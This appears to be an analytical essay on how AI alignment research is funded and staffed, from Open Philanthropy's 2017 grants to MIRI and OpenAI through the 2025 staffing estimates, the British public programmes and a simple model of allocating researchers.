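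Most of the imbalance comes from OpenAI. MIRI received about 9 per cent of the money in Ngo's list for 2017, or 27 per cent if the OpenAI grant is excluded. Karnofsky has said that the grant was partly meant to secure a seat on OpenAI's board and help with its governance at an early stage. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* defends the grant, saying that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and that OpenAI would have come into existence without the money.

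Ngo replies that the grant mattered more than its size suggested. The foundation's $30 million was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI, but they reportedly gave only $133 million, which makes the foundation's share more than 20 per cent. He also points to personal ties. The foundation disclosed that its technical advisers Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties may have influenced the decision, but we can't infer from them or from the board seat what kind of research the foundation preferred.

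### Completeness counted against the theory

Dewey explained the foundation's doubts in 2017. He described MIRI's work as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making "in a complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". He had found no case in which such a complete description had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. The nearest examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent based on it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

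Completeness made the funder more doubtful in this case, although critics say that alignment researchers find it seductive. Dewey put the chance that MIRI's theories would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25 per cent. After considering how few AI researchers supported the work, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20 per cent. He then halved this to 10 per cent because he thought that training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of would probably leave little for MIRI's theories to add.

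The views of AI researchers therefore seem to have lowered the estimate by only about five points, though Dewey's conversations with them had also influenced the first figure. Their views had a larger effect on his thinking about recruitment. He expected most of the value of the foundation's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and he didn't think an agenda with so few admirers would attract such people. Ngo objects that this meant deferring to the research taste of people who didn't yet take the risks seriously.

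Dewey thought that if the work were good basic science, a reasonable number of outside researchers would recognise it even if its aesthetic differed from theirs. Poggio's laboratory dismissed neural networks, which is a reason to doubt this. Dewey made an exception for philosophy. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a major advance even though few philosophers had taken it up, because the handful he knew to have seriously studied it thought it was. He knew of no similar group that admired the rest of the agenda.

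Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that decision was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares expected AI developers who lacked basic concepts to make similar early mistakes that would look small but be very hard to undo. This is a good argument for having the concepts, but it doesn't show that MIRI was likely to find them.

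Ngo's main argument is that MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence of deep understanding. Wei Dai answered that MIRI had also shown poor judgement, since it had spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo responded that the plan at least failed safely, because its first step was to work out the theory. Dewey gave MIRI's foresight considerable weight, and said it would be wrong to put the chance that MIRI was right as low as 1 per cent. But MIRI could have been good at noticing the problem without being good at solving it.

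Despite the low estimate, Dewey wanted the work to continue, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for people to find out if its research was more important than it seemed. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made a similar argument in a 2017 blog post, quoted in a comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*. She thought MIRI's research was useful because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. Someone could accept these arguments for theory without finding it beautiful, or even thinking it likely to work.

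### The balance in 2025

Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes an annual survey of technical AI safety. The third edition, from 2025, estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff working on some of the agendas. These estimates are rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. The estimate for research on weaker models supervising stronger ones comes from the survey's web page *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025).

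| Agenda | Main method | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Improving current models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs | Engineering | More than 500 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | Engineering | 2 to 20 |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | Mathematics | 1 to 10 |

AI companies pay for most of the work in the first row. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 21 safety papers from Anthropic and 14 from Google DeepMind. The survey also has entries for nine theoretical agendas, including Kosoy's, whose entry names three people. Counting agendas instead of people would therefore make theory seem a much larger part of the field than it is.

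The compilers admit that they mostly capture work on problems people can already write papers about, so they have probably missed some theorists. But they would have to have missed a great many to change the comparison, since even ten times ARC's highest estimate would be only a fifth of the number in the first row.

But the first row also overstates how many people chose alignment. It covers the teams that train a model after it has learned to predict text, which make models more useful and pleasant as well as safer. Many of their members would have the same jobs even if nobody worried about alignment. Wentworth's selection model can't explain their numbers either, because it describes people who set out to work on alignment and then stayed or left.

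### Two public funders that wanted theory

The UK agency ARIA sought out formal work to fund. Longterm Wiki's *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme at £59 million, or roughly $75 million, which is about five times the total of the four grants to MIRI. The wiki gives AI with provable guarantees only a 1 to 5 per cent chance of being the dominant approach when transformative AI arrives, though the programme could succeed in a few industries without its approach becoming dominant.

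*Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) gives ARIA's practical reasons for the programme. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that predicts the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. By the end, ARIA wanted to demonstrate AI that outperformed existing operations and was more robust in at least one narrow area. Full deployment in that area would need to be worth billions. ARIA argued that businesses could then use advanced AI where they need reliability, and not just in areas such as entertainment and advertising. It compared the safeguards to the engineering standards society expects of critical infrastructure.

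Someone with no taste for proofs could have made this case, just as the intelligence agencies that paid for program verification did so because they wanted computers that didn't leak secrets. Taste could still have influenced the choice, because David Dalrymple, who was first author on the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, also led the programme. When an agency gives its programme directors this much freedom, one researcher's convictions can direct a lot of money. But we can't tell from Dalrymple's enthusiasm for the method how much of it was aesthetic.

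The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invites theorists to take part in its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* says that alignment can fail because learning fails. A model may do well on its training task but act unsafely when its inputs change, when an attacker finds the worst possible prompt, or when the reward was wrong. AISI wants to know what determines how a model generalises, so that developers can control it. It is therefore asking for theory about trained networks, whereas MIRI mostly studied idealised agents.

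Wentworth once argued that public funding would be worse for alignment than no funding. He reasoned that politicians can't judge the research, so they would defer to whoever looked like an expert, and the field would fill with people whose idea of success had nothing to do with solving the problem. The two British programmes don't fit this prediction in one respect, since they sought out the kind of theoretical work he thinks others neglect, though that doesn't show whether they chose good projects.

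### How newcomers find an agenda

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied what they call the epistemic culture of AI safety, meaning its members' shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the group worked, they argue that four activities hold the community together: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the forums, decides to work on the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company.

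That student doesn't become a theorist, but the same activities could lead someone else to theory. A forecast that human-level AI is two years away makes a ten-year mathematical programme look pointless. A prize such as ARC's appeals to people who like well-defined problems. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but don't measure how many people each activity moves, so their study can't show which effect is larger.

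*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, reports that applications to the MATS training programme had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in was almost as hard as getting into Harvard. Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, a broader category than alignment. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticisms of the field more credible.

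According to Transformer, many researchers publish on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even professional alignment researchers have to earn the trust of existing members before they can join the Forum. Altair, who recently recruited for Dovetail, a small research team, said it was much easier to take on people you already know. Newcomers therefore have good reason to choose work that established researchers value, whether or not those researchers care about elegance.

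Roytburg and Miller studied insularity on a larger scale in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 89.7 per cent, so a small number of people provide many of the links between the fields.

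The separation may be less sharp than it sounds, because 51 per cent of those authors had used terms from both fields. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where a lot of alignment theory appears. It found that safety researchers mostly collaborate with each other, which would help any shared taste last. But it can't identify that taste, because it counts theorists and engineers who work on safety as one group.

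### Jobs, mentors and mathematicians

Companies pay far better than universities. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. In the discussion of Ngo's essays, one researcher estimated that a job making AI more capable would pay ten times their current income. Many people also believe they need to join a company to study the best models, although some employees say they have little more access than academics. Theorists rarely need that access, so it is an advantage only for people who do experiments.

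A company can influence its researchers' choices after it hires them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. This distortion is unrelated to elegance or ease, and it would push people away from some kinds of experiment while having little effect on abstract theory.

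Beliefs about AI timelines also affect which research people choose. Jacob Hilton, who was running ARC at the time, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel that there is no time to stand around writing papers. Such a person would prefer work with quick results even if they thought theory was more beautiful and, given ten more years, more useful. An outsider could mistake this preference for streetlighting, but it would be a sensible response to the forecast.

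Mentors and prestige help explain the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks attributed the surge of interest to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers connected with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, suggested in 2024 that some academics had taken it up because so many students wanted supervisors. They also wrote that "Funders need grant recipients." In their account, when academics move into a topic to meet student demand, the next students have more supervisors to choose from, which makes the topic more popular still. Even if the first students came for the beauty of the results, later ones could have joined without caring about it.

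Lack of money limited at least two theory groups, MIRI and Kosoy's. MIRI could have hired several more researchers in 2016 with a larger grant. Dewey wrote the next year that MIRI was short of money, while other safety work usually needed more of the foundation's staff time as well as money. Kosoy failed to raise money for a third researcher. A shortage of mathematicians and physicists could also keep theory small, but it was probably not the main obstacle for these two groups, since more money would have let them hire.

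Secure jobs might bring more mathematicians into alignment research. In the exchange with Wentworth about public money, another researcher pointed out that France had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, while the much larger United States had won 15. The researcher attributed this to France's unusually large number of permanent, publicly funded posts. France also has a long mathematical tradition and highly selective schools, so the posts may not fully explain the medals. But a young mathematician choosing between a permanent post and a one-year alignment grant might well turn down the grant just because the post is more secure.

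### Which agendas have too many people?

Judging whether an agenda is overstaffed requires at least a rough estimate of how much one more person would add. In a simple model, each doubling of an agenda's staff adds the same benefit. The value of an agenda with n people is then w × ln n, where w is its importance, and one more person adds about w/n. Total value is highest when people are divided in proportion to importance, because w/n is then the same for every agenda.

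By this rule, the foundation's 2017 grants were consistent with Dewey's beliefs. He gave MIRI's research a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly, and it received about 9 per cent of the money in Ngo's list. If its importance warranted 30 per cent, it should have received about $13 million instead of $3.75 million. Ngo's real disagreement is with Dewey's estimate, and a foundation that shared Ngo's opinion of MIRI could have followed the same rule and set a very different budget.

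Suppose that formal theory as a whole deserves 10 per cent of the weight and work on current models deserves 90. If 500 people work on current models, theory should have about 56. If only 50 of those 500 are doing alignment, and the others would be improving products anyway, theory needs only about six. Whether theory has too many people or too few can therefore depend on how many of the companies' staff are counted. The model also assumes that the first few people in an agenda are the most valuable, which may be wrong if a theory needs a large group before it makes any progress.

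ARC has at most ten people, so it would be too large relative to the full 500 only if its agenda were less than a fiftieth as important as theirs. Christiano's own estimate of ARC's chance of success is 10 per cent, well above one in fifty, though success might be worth less than he thinks. Critics of elegance could reasonably reject ARC's methods, but they would have to think very poorly of those methods to argue that too many people are using them.

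To someone who, like Wentworth, cares only about systems far more capable than people, too many researchers seem to be working on current models. A charity or government can't do much about this, because companies would pay for most of that work anyway. But if it judges grants by what its own money adds, another grant for work that companies already want is harder to justify than one for a neglected theory with a fair chance of success.

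Mechanistic interpretability is the area where an attractive idea most likely drew too many people. An article in Transformer reports that language researchers complained about newcomers rediscovering existing methods, and duplicated work is a sign of crowding even when the subject is important. Google DeepMind changed direction the same week the article appeared, which suggests that some of the people improving sparse autoencoders could have done more good elsewhere. But people crowded around one method, and Cammarata's return to neurons suggests that interpretability may have had enough people but too few different ideas.
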